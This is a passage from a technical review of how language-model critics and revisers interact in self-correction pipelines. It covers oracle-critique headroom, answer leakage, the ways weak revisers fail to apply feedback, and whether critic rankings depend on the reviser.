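In support of the second explanation, Yang and colleagues point out that the larger critic's more complete feedback brought only modest improvements. Kim and colleagues also found that larger critics wrote better critiques, but that a fixed reviser gained little from them. However, the same result would appear if the reviser had found the errors missing from a less complete critique by itself. In the model, a reviser that ignores useful information has a low u, while one that doesn't need it has a high p₀. A better reviser would solve the first problem, but the second requires harder tasks. Yang and colleagues used only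 meeting plans with at most five people and puzzles with at most ten cells, because even their largest models struggled with harder ones. Using these easier tasks makes it more likely that the largest reviser could manage without a complete critique.

The critic curve might be steeper with a middling reviser and flat again with a very weak one. The experiment can't test this, because every reviser in the critic comparisons had at least 8 billion parameters.

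With the smallest critic, the average gain across all six reviser sizes was about the same as with the largest reviser alone, so weaker revisers must have made some use of critiques. But that average could hide gains that rise and then fall as revisers get larger. The average for the largest reviser also includes answers from weak generators, which probably contained more errors to fix.

### Measuring headroom with an oracle critique

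Giving the same reviser an oracle critique would help decide between these explanations. Let V₀ be the reviser's score without a critique, V_C its score with critic C, and V* its score with an oracle critique. The *headroom* is V* − V₀, and the fraction of it that the critic recovers is

(V_C − V₀) / (V* − V₀).

In the simple model a perfect oracle has d = 1, so the headroom is (1 − p₀)u. The same factor shrinks the differences between critics, and the fraction of the headroom that a critic recovers is d. The headroom is 9.5 points for the weak and strong revisers and 64 points for the middling one. An experimenter could measure it in a small pilot and, if it is only 9.5 points, choose another reviser or harder tasks before comparing critics.

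Large headroom in Yang and colleagues' experiment would mean that critics of every size missed something the reviser could have used. If headroom were small, a V* near 100% would indicate a ceiling, and a low V* would suggest that the reviser couldn't use even good critiques.

*CriticEval* (2024) includes an early measurement of this kind, with human critiques in place of an oracle. InternLM2-20B-Chat revised answers on tasks with objective scoring. Its corrections scored 7.2 with critiques from Llama2-70B-Chat, 10.3 with its own critiques and 50.5 with human critiques. A reader who saw only the first two scores might have concluded that the model was a poor reviser.

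Cupiał and colleagues gave critics the correct answer or a full solution in their four-by-four design with Gemma 4 models and a longer history. They still told the critics not to reveal the answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the ten attempts and all sixteen pairs.

| Task | No access | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH Linguini | 15.1% | 33.1% | not run |
| Omni-MATH | 42.8% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
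| ARC-AGI1 | 30.3% | 32.8% | not run |
| Codeforces | 54.7% | not run | 55.6% |

On Linguini, accuracy by the tenth attempt rose from 19.5% with ordinary critics to 46.3%. Without any critique, the same four revisers averaged 17.5%, also by the tenth attempt. Ordinary critics therefore closed about 2 points, or 7%, of the 29-point gap between 17.5% and 46.3%. With the best of all thirteen critics for each reviser, the average was 28.7%, which closed 39% of the gap. These fractions are approximate because the best-critic runs showed the models only one earlier round, and because choosing the best critic afterwards favours lucky ones. Even so, the revisers could clearly have improved much more than they did with ordinary critics.

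Access to the solution made almost no difference on Codeforces. The critics already saw which tests a program had failed, so they may have had most of the information they needed. On ARC-AGI1 they also received details from the checker, and accuracy by the tenth attempt rose only from 36.2% to 40.8%. Neither result means that critiques were useless on these tasks, because the baseline was critics that already had help rather than no critique.

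The critics had no such help on Omni-MATH, yet giving them the answer improved the average by less than 5 points, and giving them a full solution did no better. The right answer to an olympiad problem doesn't show a critic where the reviser's argument went wrong, and the reviser still has to produce a correct argument.

Even a critic that has the answer can write a poor critique, so measured headroom may be too low. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answers, with full solutions where available, and had it guide other models through up to ten attempts. On MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, a classifier attributed 28% of Claude 3.7's remaining errors to poor feedback and 65% to the reviser's failure to use good feedback. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it attributed all remaining errors to the reviser.

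Jiang and colleagues also show that repeated attempts can leave little room for better feedback to raise scores. GPQA questions have four options, so a model can eventually find the right one by elimination. Llama-4-Maverick reached about 86% on GPQA when told only that its answer was wrong, and 96.5% with detailed feedback. The gain was larger on AIME, where guessing rarely works. There, detailed feedback raised the score from about 47% to 73%, although this is a difference of only eight problems out of 30.

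### When the critic gives the answer away

The main objection to oracle critiques is that a critic given the answer may reveal it. The reviser can then copy the answer, and the measured headroom includes gains that no critic without the answer could have produced. Ordinary critics therefore all seem to recover too small a fraction of the headroom, but their ranking doesn't change because each critic's gain is divided by the same headroom.

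For this reason, Cupiał and colleagues treat their results with answer access as an upper bound. Their check for giveaways flagged more critiques with answer access than without it, but no more than 5%.

Even a 5% leak rate could affect many problems, because a reviser can receive nine critiques of the same problem. If each critique had an independent 5% chance of revealing the answer, 37% of the problems that went through all nine would have at least one leak. About 80% of the Linguini problems remained unsolved with ordinary critics, so leaks could affect about 30% of all problems, more than enough to account for the 27-point rise in final accuracy. The true effect is probably smaller, since 5% was the maximum and leaks may cluster on the same problems. At a rate of 1%, leaks would affect only about 7% of all problems. The audit therefore doesn't show how much of the rise came from better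 criticism.

Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by using a program to replace the correct final answer with a placeholder wherever it appeared in the feedback. This stops direct copying but leaves the intermediate steps, so a critique that ends with "add 17 and 25" still reveals the answer.

Critics can also leak answers they have worked out themselves. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that compared model sizes, studied critics for mathematics in *DeepCritic*. They marked one critic's revision results as biased because the critic had produced correct answers while checking solutions, despite instructions to stop at the first wrong step.

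One way to estimate the effect of leakage is to remove every problem with a flagged critique from all the conditions and recalculate the headroom. This may remove too many hard problems, because they go through more critiques and so have more chances of a leak. Another way is to give the reviser, after the critique, a variant of the problem with different numbers but the same likely mistake. A reviser that only copied the answer would get the variant wrong, while one that understood the criticism would have a better chance.

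## Why do weak revisers fail to use correct critiques?

The simple model above represented each reviser's uptake with a single number, u, but turning a correct critique into a correct change takes several steps. The reviser has to understand the critique, find the part of the answer it concerns, work out the right replacement and leave the rest unchanged.

### Four steps between a critique and a repair

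| Step | What failure looks like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the critique | The reviser acknowledges the critique but does not act on it | Ask it to restate the requested change before revising |
| Locate the fault | It changes parts that the critique never questioned | Mark the faulty passage and see whether revisions improve |
| Produce the right change | It rewrites the right passage, but the new version is also wrong | Supply the correct replacement and see whether revisions improve |
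| Keep the rest intact | It fixes the fault and adds errors elsewhere | Compare the other parts before and after |

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model misunderstanding feedback. After a long explanation, a user told a leading commercial model to be concise. The model said it would keep its responses concise from then on, but it didn't shorten the explanation. Another leading model shortened the explanation when given the same request.

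Two examples from *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of sixteen recent models revising their work, illustrate the next two steps. GPT-5.2, playing an adviser on side jobs, had instructions to decline off-topic questions but answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that it should have declined, but in each revision it kept its argument and changed only the side job it recommended. DeepSeek V4 Pro, playing a strength coach for women, correctly refused a request from a player on a men's netball team, but the grading rules required it to give the user's gender as the reason. It found the right sentence to change and reworded it four times, but still gave the netball team as the reason.

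If a reviser must succeed at all four steps, its uptake is the product of its success rates. A reviser that manages each step 90% of the time has an uptake of only 66%. Keeping the rest of the answer intact gets harder as answers get longer. If a reviser preserves each correct part with probability 0.95, it will preserve all ten parts of a ten-part answer only 60% of the time. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it could carry out every critique perfectly and still fail on 40% of such answers.

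To find out whether the critique or the reviser caused the failure, an experimenter can give the same answer and critique to a stronger reviser. If the stronger reviser succeeds with the critique but fails without it, the critique was probably good enough. For tasks with checkable rules, a program can write a critique that lists every violation, which removes most doubt about the critique's quality.

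Weak revisers may fail at different steps. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested models on revising their own work, using separate tests of error detection and experiments with oracle help. The step that caused most of the failures varied with both the task and the model.

### Small revisers that damage good answers

Yang and colleagues found that weak revisers often made answers worse. In their main experiment, which used 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models as generator and critic, the revised answers scored lower than the initial ones in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size. The 0.6-billion-parameter reviser lowered the score on all five tasks, while the 14-billion and 32-billion revisers never did. Scores fell in 9 of 30 combinations when the generator and critic had 14 billion parameters and in 8 of 30 when they had 8 billion, perhaps because weaker generators make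 more errors, so a reviser has fewer correct answers to spoil. With Gemma 3, scores fell in 8 of 20 combinations.

Yang and colleagues then read 50 cases in which the 0.6-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter revisers worked from the same answer and critique, and the small reviser's version was worse than both the initial answer and the large reviser's version. In 41 cases, the critique was not misleading, but the small reviser altered correct parts of the answer while trying to apply it. In one logic puzzle, for instance, it changed assignments that were already right, whereas the large reviser made only the edits the critique called for. In the other 9 cases, the critique was misleading, and the small reviser followed it while the large one ignored it and kept the original solution.

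The 41 cases are good evidence that a weak reviser can fail to use a sound critique. But Yang and colleagues included only cases where the large reviser did better, which leaves out every case where a bad critique misled both revisers. The 82% is therefore not the share of all failures caused by the reviser. Some of the 41 critiques may also have given the small reviser little help, since "not misleading" includes imperfect critiques.

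In these experiments the reviser rewrote the whole answer, so it had to copy every correct part as well as fix the wrong one. An experimenter could instead ask only for the replacement passage and have a program insert it. If the small reviser did much better that way, its main problem would be copying.

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) measured this kind of damage with programming models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A program ran the code against tests and passed any error message to the reviser. The process normally stopped once the code passed, but McAndrews also tested revisers without that rule, so they reworked correct code too. Llama 3.2 3B then broke 33 of the 76 programs it had got right (43%), and 43 of 69 correct programs written by a smaller Qwen model (62%). Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, which is the same size as Llama but specialises in code, broke 19 of the 132 it had got right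 (14%). These counts come from single runs on different sets of programs, but the gap between the two 3-billion models is far too large to be chance, so specialised training can evidently make a small reviser much less likely to break correct code.

The error messages also make it possible to compare clear and vague feedback. The table shows the share of failed programs that revisers fixed for each type of error, with ranges across combinations of models.

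| Error | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 50–67% | 25–55% |
| Invalid syntax | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong data type | 33–67% | 22–67% |
| Wrong result | 4–24% | 7–35% |

The syntax figures come from very few cases. The feedback is partly responsible for the low rates for wrong results, which may look like a failure of uptake alone. The message for an undefined name includes the name and the line number. For a wrong result it may give only the expected and actual values, so the reviser has to diagnose the error as well as fix it. McAndrews also had no control in which the reviser tried again without the error message, and a slip such as a misspelt name could easily disappear on a second attempt.

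On two HumanEval problems, the models clearly failed to use correct feedback. Every model tested kept using the same non-existent name, even though the error message identified it each time.

Saunders and colleagues found such failures in small models in 2022. Nathani, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *MAF*, a system that combined feedback from several specialised critics. They reported, without giving figures, that the small open models LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna often failed to follow feedback. These models could write decent first solutions but not improve them. The models also had trouble fitting all the feedback into their short context windows, so part of the problem may have been too much text.

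### Strong revisers that stop improving

In *Feedback Friction*, the most detailed study of revisers failing to use good feedback, Jiang and colleagues tested some of the strongest models of early 2025: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and five-digit multiplication. After each wrong answer, the reviser received feedback along with all its earlier attempts, and could try up to ten times.

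There were three levels of feedback:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong;
- feedback written by the reviser itself after it had seen the correct answer, and the worked solution if there was one;
- feedback written by GPT-4.1 mini with the same information.

Jiang and colleagues compared all three levels using the Llama models, which did better at each higher level. On AIME 2024, feedback from GPT-4.1 mini raised final accuracy by 27 to 33 percentage points over the bare statement, which is eight to ten more of the 30 problems. The revisers therefore used a good deal of the feedback.

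Scores typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The "friction" is the gap between a reviser's final score and the score Jiang and colleagues estimated it could have reached by using all the good feedback. For the best revisers, this gap was 15 to 25 points on AIME and 3 to 8 points on GPQA. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication. No reviser got above 20% when the digits had to be treated as base 16, but the feedback on that task was also poorer.

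The estimated target depends on the classification of remaining errors mentioned earlier, which Jiang and colleagues did with another model, o4-mini. Across four tasks, o4-mini labeled 63% to 100% of the two Claude models' remaining errors as resistance and at most 31% as poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. However, some of the error percentages are based on very few errors. On GPQA, the split for Claude with extended thinking was 85.7% to 14.3%, which would result from six errors to one.

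"Resistance" is also a misleading name for the category. The instructions to o4-mini defined it as failing to incorporate feedback properly, which could describe a reviser that ignored the feedback or one that accepted it and then got the algebra wrong. Failures at any of the four steps could receive this label.

One published example suggests that the reviser was not at fault in some of these cases. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. The feedback hinted that another crop had come first but did not say outright that wheat was wrong. Scout answered wheat again, citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance, but a reviser that lacks a fact can't work it out from a hint to reconsider. Forbidding the critic to reveal the answer does less harm in mathematics, where the critic can point to a faulty step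 and the reviser can redo it.

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models. Increasing output randomness each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Adding a rule against repeats worked better. The reviser generated 25 answers, and a program discarded any it had already given and chose one of the rest at random. Scores still fell short of the target. On multiple-choice questions, the rule also works by elimination, so better scores there don't show that revisers got better at using the feedback.

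They also tested several possible causes. Revisers that were more confident in their first answers were no less likely to improve. How well known a question's subject was, as measured by Wikipedia page views, had no consistent relationship with improvement. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit, so longer calculations didn't explain the failures either. The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one model still got wrong after all the feedback, only two were missed by all three. The failures therefore depend more on how a particular model handles a particular question than on the question alone.

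### Does a weak reviser have to be a small one?

A different team (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the doubt about feedback quality in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as hitting an exact word count while keeping certain phrases, putting given words in given positions, or avoiding forbidden words. After every draft, the program listed all remaining violations and decided whether the draft succeeded. Each of 19 models attempted 480 cases of each of three task types, with up to eight revisions per case.

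Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The best models of 2026 therefore show almost no friction on this kind of task. Within the standard Qwen3 series, average success rose steadily with size, from 17.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 56.0% at 32 billion. Size predicted very little between families. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, well above Qwen3 32B and slightly above Llama 3.1 70B, which averaged 72.6%.

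Those averages include differences in the first drafts, so Jiang, Liu and colleagues had four models revise the same 240 drafts, all written by Llama 3.1 8B, to an exact length. Llama 3.1 8B reached that length on 76.2% of the drafts, Gemma 2 9B on 33.8%, Qwen3 14B on 17.1% and GLM-4 9B on 12.9%. Llama did even better on the other three models' drafts than on its own, so its advantage did not come just from revising familiar text.

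Another test kept the draft fixed and varied only the number of words to add or remove. A request to cut ten words is hard to misunderstand and doesn't require finding a particular fault, so it mainly tests whether the reviser can make the right change. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged for every request tested between cutting 10 words and adding 20. Both patterns held on new texts. They may reflect counting ability more than the ability to use criticism in general, since a model that can't count words might still correct a false statement when someone points it out.

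In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the reviser also repeated an earlier draft exactly at least once. Deleting the earlier conversation, while keeping the current draft and feedback, made some models less likely to repeat themselves. In selected length cases where Llama 3.1 8B had repeated itself, this made it 42 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%. For GLM-4 9B, the gains were 49 and 5 points, with a final success rate of 8%. The rule against repeats in *Feedback Friction* had a similar weakness, because it is much easier to make a reviser change its answer than to make it correct the error.

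Yen and colleagues found the same mixture of failures in programming, instruction following and questions about specialised material. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge how much of the preceding feedback each of 842 revisions addressed. By its judgement, 22% addressed none of the feedback, 34% some and 44% all. In programming, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the failed program, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement the previous version had met. This was most common on tasks with many separate requirements, as would be expected if each revision has a small chance of breaking each requirement.

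Their results also suggest that the critique, rather than the reviser, may be at fault when a revision fails. On the specialised questions, they measured the share of initially missed requirements that were met in the best later attempt. Five models repaired 36.8% with critiques from a critic that hadn't seen the grading rules, about the same as the 36.5% they repaired in fresh attempts with no feedback. With a critic that had seen the rules, the same models repaired 73.8%. The revisers could clearly use a critique that contained the right information, although some of this gain must come from learning what the graders wanted.

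Skill at using feedback was largely separate from skill at the task. Across 26 pairs of models and benchmarks, the gain from four more independent attempts had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the gain from four revisions with feedback. On HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart after five independent attempts, but 51.7 points apart after five attempts with details of the failed tests. A reviser can therefore be weak at using critiques without being weak at solving problems. Weak problem solvers can also use critiques well, since some of the smallest models in Cupiał and colleagues' experiment made large gains on Codeforces with the best critic.

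Raw gains can still make a weak reviser look better at using feedback than it is. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* concluded that smaller models benefit far more from feedback than larger ones. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 26% to 53% for the small reviser and from 70% to 89% for the large one. But the small reviser had far more left to fix. With feedback, it fixed 36% of the problems it couldn't solve unaided, while the large reviser fixed 63% of the problems it couldn't solve unaided. With the deliberately inserted errors described earlier, the two shares were nearly equal. Realistic feedback may have been harder for the small reviser to apply, or the problems left over may have been harder.

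### Training revisers to use feedback

Jiang and colleagues suggested training as the most promising next step, and Klissarov and colleagues tried it. In their method, a "student" model attempts a problem, and a "teacher" with access to the solution comments on any wrong answer without revealing the right one. The teacher can be the same model as the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution. The student earns a reward only if it reaches the correct answer within a limited number of turns, so reinforcement learning favours making good use of the comments.

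A comparison with ordinary training on single attempts tested whether training with feedback improved uptake of critiques and not just mathematics. Both kinds of training improved Gemma 3 12B's first answer by about the same amount, but only the model trained with feedback pulled further ahead with each round. After training with feedback on mathematics alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of difficult applied mathematics problems. On one problem, Flash without this training repeated its wrong answer after two detailed corrections, while the trained version changed its approach and solved it.

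The training also carried over to other tasks with a teacher. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on single attempts | Trained with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Two-thirds of the total gain comes from Linguini. This fits with Cupiał and colleagues' finding that there was much room for improvement on the same puzzles when critics knew the answer. The teacher here also knew the answer, but it gave the solution away in only about 0.3% of cases, according to a check.

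Klissarov and colleagues ask whether such training might also make models sycophantic, or too ready to agree. The risk is plausible because during training the teacher gave feedback only after a wrong answer and always had the correct one, so the student never needed to learn to reject advice. The small reviser that Paul and colleagues trained on perfect feedback did rely on whatever feedback it received, including errors. Such a reviser increases both the benefit of good critics and the harm of bad ones, so differences between critics look larger than they would with an untrained reviser.

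Training the reviser also makes new results hard to compare with old ones. Suppose a reviser fixes 20% of errors unaided and has an uptake of 0.4. With a critic that is right half the time, the simple model gives a score of 36%. If training raises the uptake to 0.7, a worse critic that is right 40% of the time scores 42.4%. A reader comparing the two scores would think critics had improved.

Subtracting each reviser's no-critique score doesn't solve this, because the critique-specific gain also depends on uptake. In the example, the gain rises from 16 points to 22.4 even though the critic got worse. The no-critique score can also change. Paul and colleagues' small model got 34.1% of equations right after ordinary training and 39.8% after training with feedback, even without a critic at test time. An experimenter who changes revisers therefore needs to run at least one old critic with the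 new reviser on the same initial answers, and to run a new no-critique control. The change in the old critic's score shows how much of any apparent progress came from the reviser.

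## Does the best critic depend on which model revises?

Running an old critic with a new reviser is a fair check on progress only if critics rank in roughly the same order from one reviser to the next. If the order changes, a ranking of critics means little unless it is reported with the reviser used. The two views on how often the order changes differ over what makes a critique good.

### Two views of critique quality

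On one view, a critique's accuracy and completeness don't depend on who reads it, and a good test should measure them despite the reviser's influence. Benchmarks that give each critic a single score depend on this assumption. In RealCritic, for example, Tang and colleagues treat the corrections that follow a model's critiques as a measure of how well the model criticises in general.

Kim and colleagues defend the other view, that a critique's usefulness depends on the reviser. Accurate advice doesn't help a reviser that can't carry it out, and advice that is easy to carry out may produce only superficial edits.

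The two views predict different results when every critic is paired with every reviser. If quality depends only on the critique, the critics should rank in the same order under every reviser, although the gaps between them may shrink near a ceiling or floor. If usefulness depends on the reviser, the order may change, so that the best critic for one reviser is not the best for another.

The simple model of ceilings and floors assumes the first view. In that model, two critics' scores differ by (1 − p₀)u(d₂ − d₁), which can shrink to zero but never change sign. The critics' ranking can reverse from one reviser to another only if uptake depends on the critique as well as on the reviser. In this invented example, critic A suggests small local changes, and critic B is right more often but asks for a thorough redesign. The last two columns show shares of the errors that the reviser couldn't fix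 unaided.

| | Critiques that are correct | Uptake, weak reviser | Uptake, strong reviser | Fixed by weak reviser | Fixed by strong reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 60% | 70% | 95% | 42% | 57% |
| Critic B | 80% | 40% | 90% | 32% | 72% |

Critic A is better for the weak reviser and critic B is better for the strong one, so the best critic depends on the reviser. Showing that the strong reviser gains more from both critics would not establish this, because that also happens in tables where one critic is best for every reviser.

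Earlier results are mixed. One of the critics that Yu and colleagues trained ranked first with three revisers and last with two others, though each reviser revised its own answers. Cupiał and colleagues found that one critic was best for 10 of 13 revisers in olympiad mathematics, but on the language puzzles five critics were each best for at least one reviser. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, since the leading critics often had similar scores.

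*Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) provides evidence that accuracy alone doesn't make a critique useful. It studies groups of models solving hard mathematics problems, and measures separately whether reviewers detect errors, whether the next solution reflects their criticism, and whether the change repairs the error. Higher reviewer precision did not guarantee better results, possibly because the solver didn't fully take in the criticism or gave it less weight than its own earlier reasoning. But the main setting used the same model for every role, so the result doesn't show that the best reviewer depends on the solver.

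### Larger critics and larger revisers

Kim and colleagues tested the effects of critic and reviser size separately on 1,000 WritingBench examples, using models without special training. To test critic size, they gave the same reviser the same answer with a critique from either a smaller or a larger critic. To test reviser size, they gave a smaller and a larger reviser the same answer and critique.

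They took three measurements, all on a ten-point scale. A judge model rated the quality of each critique without seeing any revision. It also rated adherence, which is how fully and faithfully the revision implemented the critique. The third measurement, revision gain, came from the benchmark's own scoring. This table shows the change when a larger critic replaced a smaller one.

| Reviser | Critics | Critique quality | Adherence | Revision gain |
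|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3, 8B to 32B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3, 8B to 32B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3, 8B to 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama, 8B to 70B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, 8B to 70B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |

The next table gives the change when a larger reviser replaced a smaller one.

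| Writer of the initial answer | Critic | Revisers | Adherence | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 4B to 32B | +1.296 | +0.375 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 8B to 32B | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.3-70B | 3B to 70B | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 8B to 70B | +1.094 | +0.322 |

On average, a larger critic added 0.09 to the revision gain and a larger reviser added 0.39. Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness isn't intrinsic. The results do show that a critique's effect depends on the reviser, because larger revisers carried out identical critiques much more fully.

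The larger critic led to a slightly larger gain with all five revisers, as the first view predicts, so the results don't show that the critics' ranking depends on the reviser. But the test had little chance of finding such a dependence. It compared only two critics per model family, and their quality ratings differed by at most a third of a point, which left little difference for a reviser to reverse.

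The gains from larger revisers are also hard to attribute to the critique, because there was no control in which those revisers worked without one. A 70-billion-parameter model would probably improve a 3-billion-parameter model's story by rewriting it without any advice. The adherence ratings are better evidence, but when a critique is broad, a judge may rate a rewrite as following it because the rewrite is better overall.

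Replacing the Qwen3-8B critic with the 32B one lowered adherence for two revisers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a *reachability gap*, in which a critique requires more than the reviser can do. One task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The 8B critic suggested adding a rival, connecting calligraphy to freedom and showing the journey's effect on society. The 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated the second critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the Qwen3-8B reviser's adherence fell from 8.75 to 3.50. The reviser adopted a few of the suggested symbols but didn't connect the rival to the climax.

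In another case, the larger critic's feedback was that a love poem should have 12 to 14 lines and a seasonal progression. The reviser produced 17 lines and no progression. For a report on quantum computing, the larger critic's feedback was to name recent studies. The reviser had no way to look them up and added citations with little support.

Kim and colleagues chose these cases because they fit the pattern, and they warn against concluding that smaller critics are better in general. Lower adherence also doesn't necessarily mean a worse revision. The judge's criteria included how completely the reviser adopted the critique, which is harder when the critique makes many requests. A reviser that carries out five of ten suggestions may improve a text more than one that carries out three of three. This would explain why the Qwen3-8B reviser gained slightly more from the larger critic even though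 its adherence fell.

### Rewarding a critique for what the reviser does with it

If usefulness depends on the reviser, a critic's training should take the reviser into account. Kim and colleagues designed a reward for this purpose called TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score). A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the initial answer, the critique and the revision together, and gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

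- critique quality, meaning whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and possible to act on;
- uptake, meaning whether the revision follows it;
- targeted gain, meaning whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique addressed;
- faithfulness, meaning whether the critique and the revision both keep to the original task.

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which is the only score used as the reward. No formula combines the four diagnostics. The judge writes them first so that the final score follows from an explicit assessment.

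During training, the critic writes four critiques of each answer and the same reviser revises the answer from each. If the four final scores are r₁ to r₄, critique i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the four scores) / (standard deviation of the four scores),

and training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely. Each group is in effect a small fixed-reviser experiment.

Kim and colleagues trained two more critics with simpler rewards. One reward depended only on whether the revision was better than the initial answer, and the other only on the quality of the critique. All three trained critics were versions of Qwen3-8B. They also tested gpt-oss-120B as a critic without training it. Here a Qwen3-8B reviser with no extra training revised the same answers using each critic's critiques. Scores are out of 100, and the last column subtracts the 0.97 points that this reviser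 gained without a critique.

| Critic | Revision gain | Critique-specific gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 | +0.52 |
| Trained for critique quality | +1.90 | +0.93 |
| Trained for outcome | +2.11 | +1.14 |
| Trained with TAISCORE | +2.78 | +1.81 |

After the subtraction, the TAISCORE critic added about 1.6 times as much as the outcome critic, nearly twice as much as the quality critic, and more than three times as much as a far larger untrained model. Shuffling its critiques between answers removed the benefit.

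Kim and colleagues attribute the lead over the outcome critic to better credit assignment, since a critique can earn an outcome reward for an improvement it didn't cause. This is plausible, but the outcome reward was also coarser, with only three values: 1 for a better revision, 0.5 for an equal one and 0 for a worse one. If all four revisions beat the initial answer, all four critiques got the same reward and the critic learned nothing from them. A ten-point score can still distinguish them. Testing an outcome reward on a ten-point scale would have shown how much of the lead came from reading the critique and how much from finer scoring.

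Another judge model might also disagree with the one that assigned the rewards, so Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions with the same instructions. When both judges had a preference between two critiques, they preferred the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They shared a top choice for 89.5% of prompts, but this figure is less informative because all critiques tied for the top score counted as top choices.

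### Does it help to tailor a critic to its reviser?

Kim and colleagues tested the reviser-relative view more directly. They trained three critics from the same copy of Qwen3-8B, with the same reward and amount of training, changing only the reviser each worked with (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B). They then used each critic to help train a Qwen3-8B writer. The writer revised its answers using the critiques, a judge picked the revisions that were better than the originals, and the writer learned to prefer them. The scores are for the trained writer's answers without any critique.

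| Reviser the critic trained with | Gain over untrained writer | Writer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (matched) | +3.63 | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.75 | 75.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.29 | 74.62 |

The matched critic did best, but critics trained with other models produced most of the same gain. The critic trained with Llama-3.2-3B produced 63% of the matched critic's gain, and the one trained with Qwen3-4B produced 76%.

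The loss from a mismatch looks larger when the mismatched critics are compared with other critics in the same training process. Untrained gpt-oss-120B gave a gain of 3.08 points, and the critic trained only for critique quality, not for any particular reviser, gave 2.85. Both gains were larger than those from the two mismatched critics. Training a critic for the wrong reviser may therefore be worse than not training it for a particular reviser at all.

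However, the three critics also rank in order of their revisers' size, which could explain the result instead. A more capable reviser follows good advice more reliably, so its revisions may give the critic clearer feedback about which critiques were good. Training with Qwen3-8B could then produce the best critic for every reviser, as the first view would predict. The experiment had only one target model, so it can't distinguish this from a benefit of matching. Training Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with each of the three critics as well would cover all nine pairings of critic and target model. If each model gained most from the critic trained with it, that would suggest matching helps.

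The test also has smaller limitations. Each critic seems to have been trained only once, so the variation between repeated evaluations (about 0.1 points) doesn't include variation between training runs. A judge also filtered out unsuccessful revisions before the writer learned from them, which hides some of the harm from bad critiques. In the earlier comparison of rewards, the TAISCORE critic led the outcome critic by 0.67 points in direct revision but by only 0.33 after this kind of training.

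Kim and colleagues then retrained the critic as the writer improved, alternating between the two for three rounds. This raised the final score from 75.96 to 76.72 with the same total amount of training data. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human readers preferred the resulting answers to those from a single round by 36 to 5, with 8 ties. The improvement may partly come from the writer rather than the critic, because alternating also gives the writer new examples based on its own latest answers.

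*Prompt Codebooks* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a related critic in prompt optimisation, where the critic comments on parts of a prompt instead of an answer. When LLaMA-3.1-8B carried out the tasks, a trained critic based on the same model led to an average score of about 49.4, compared with 46.6 for a trained critic of the same size from the Qwen3 family. This comparison also tested only one target model, so LLaMA-3.1-8B may simply have been the better critic.

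### Must a critic be as able as the reviser?

If matching matters, one might expect a critic to need at least the reviser's ability. The simple model implies otherwise. Suppose again that a wrong critique makes the reviser abandon a correct fix with probability h. The critique-specific gain is then

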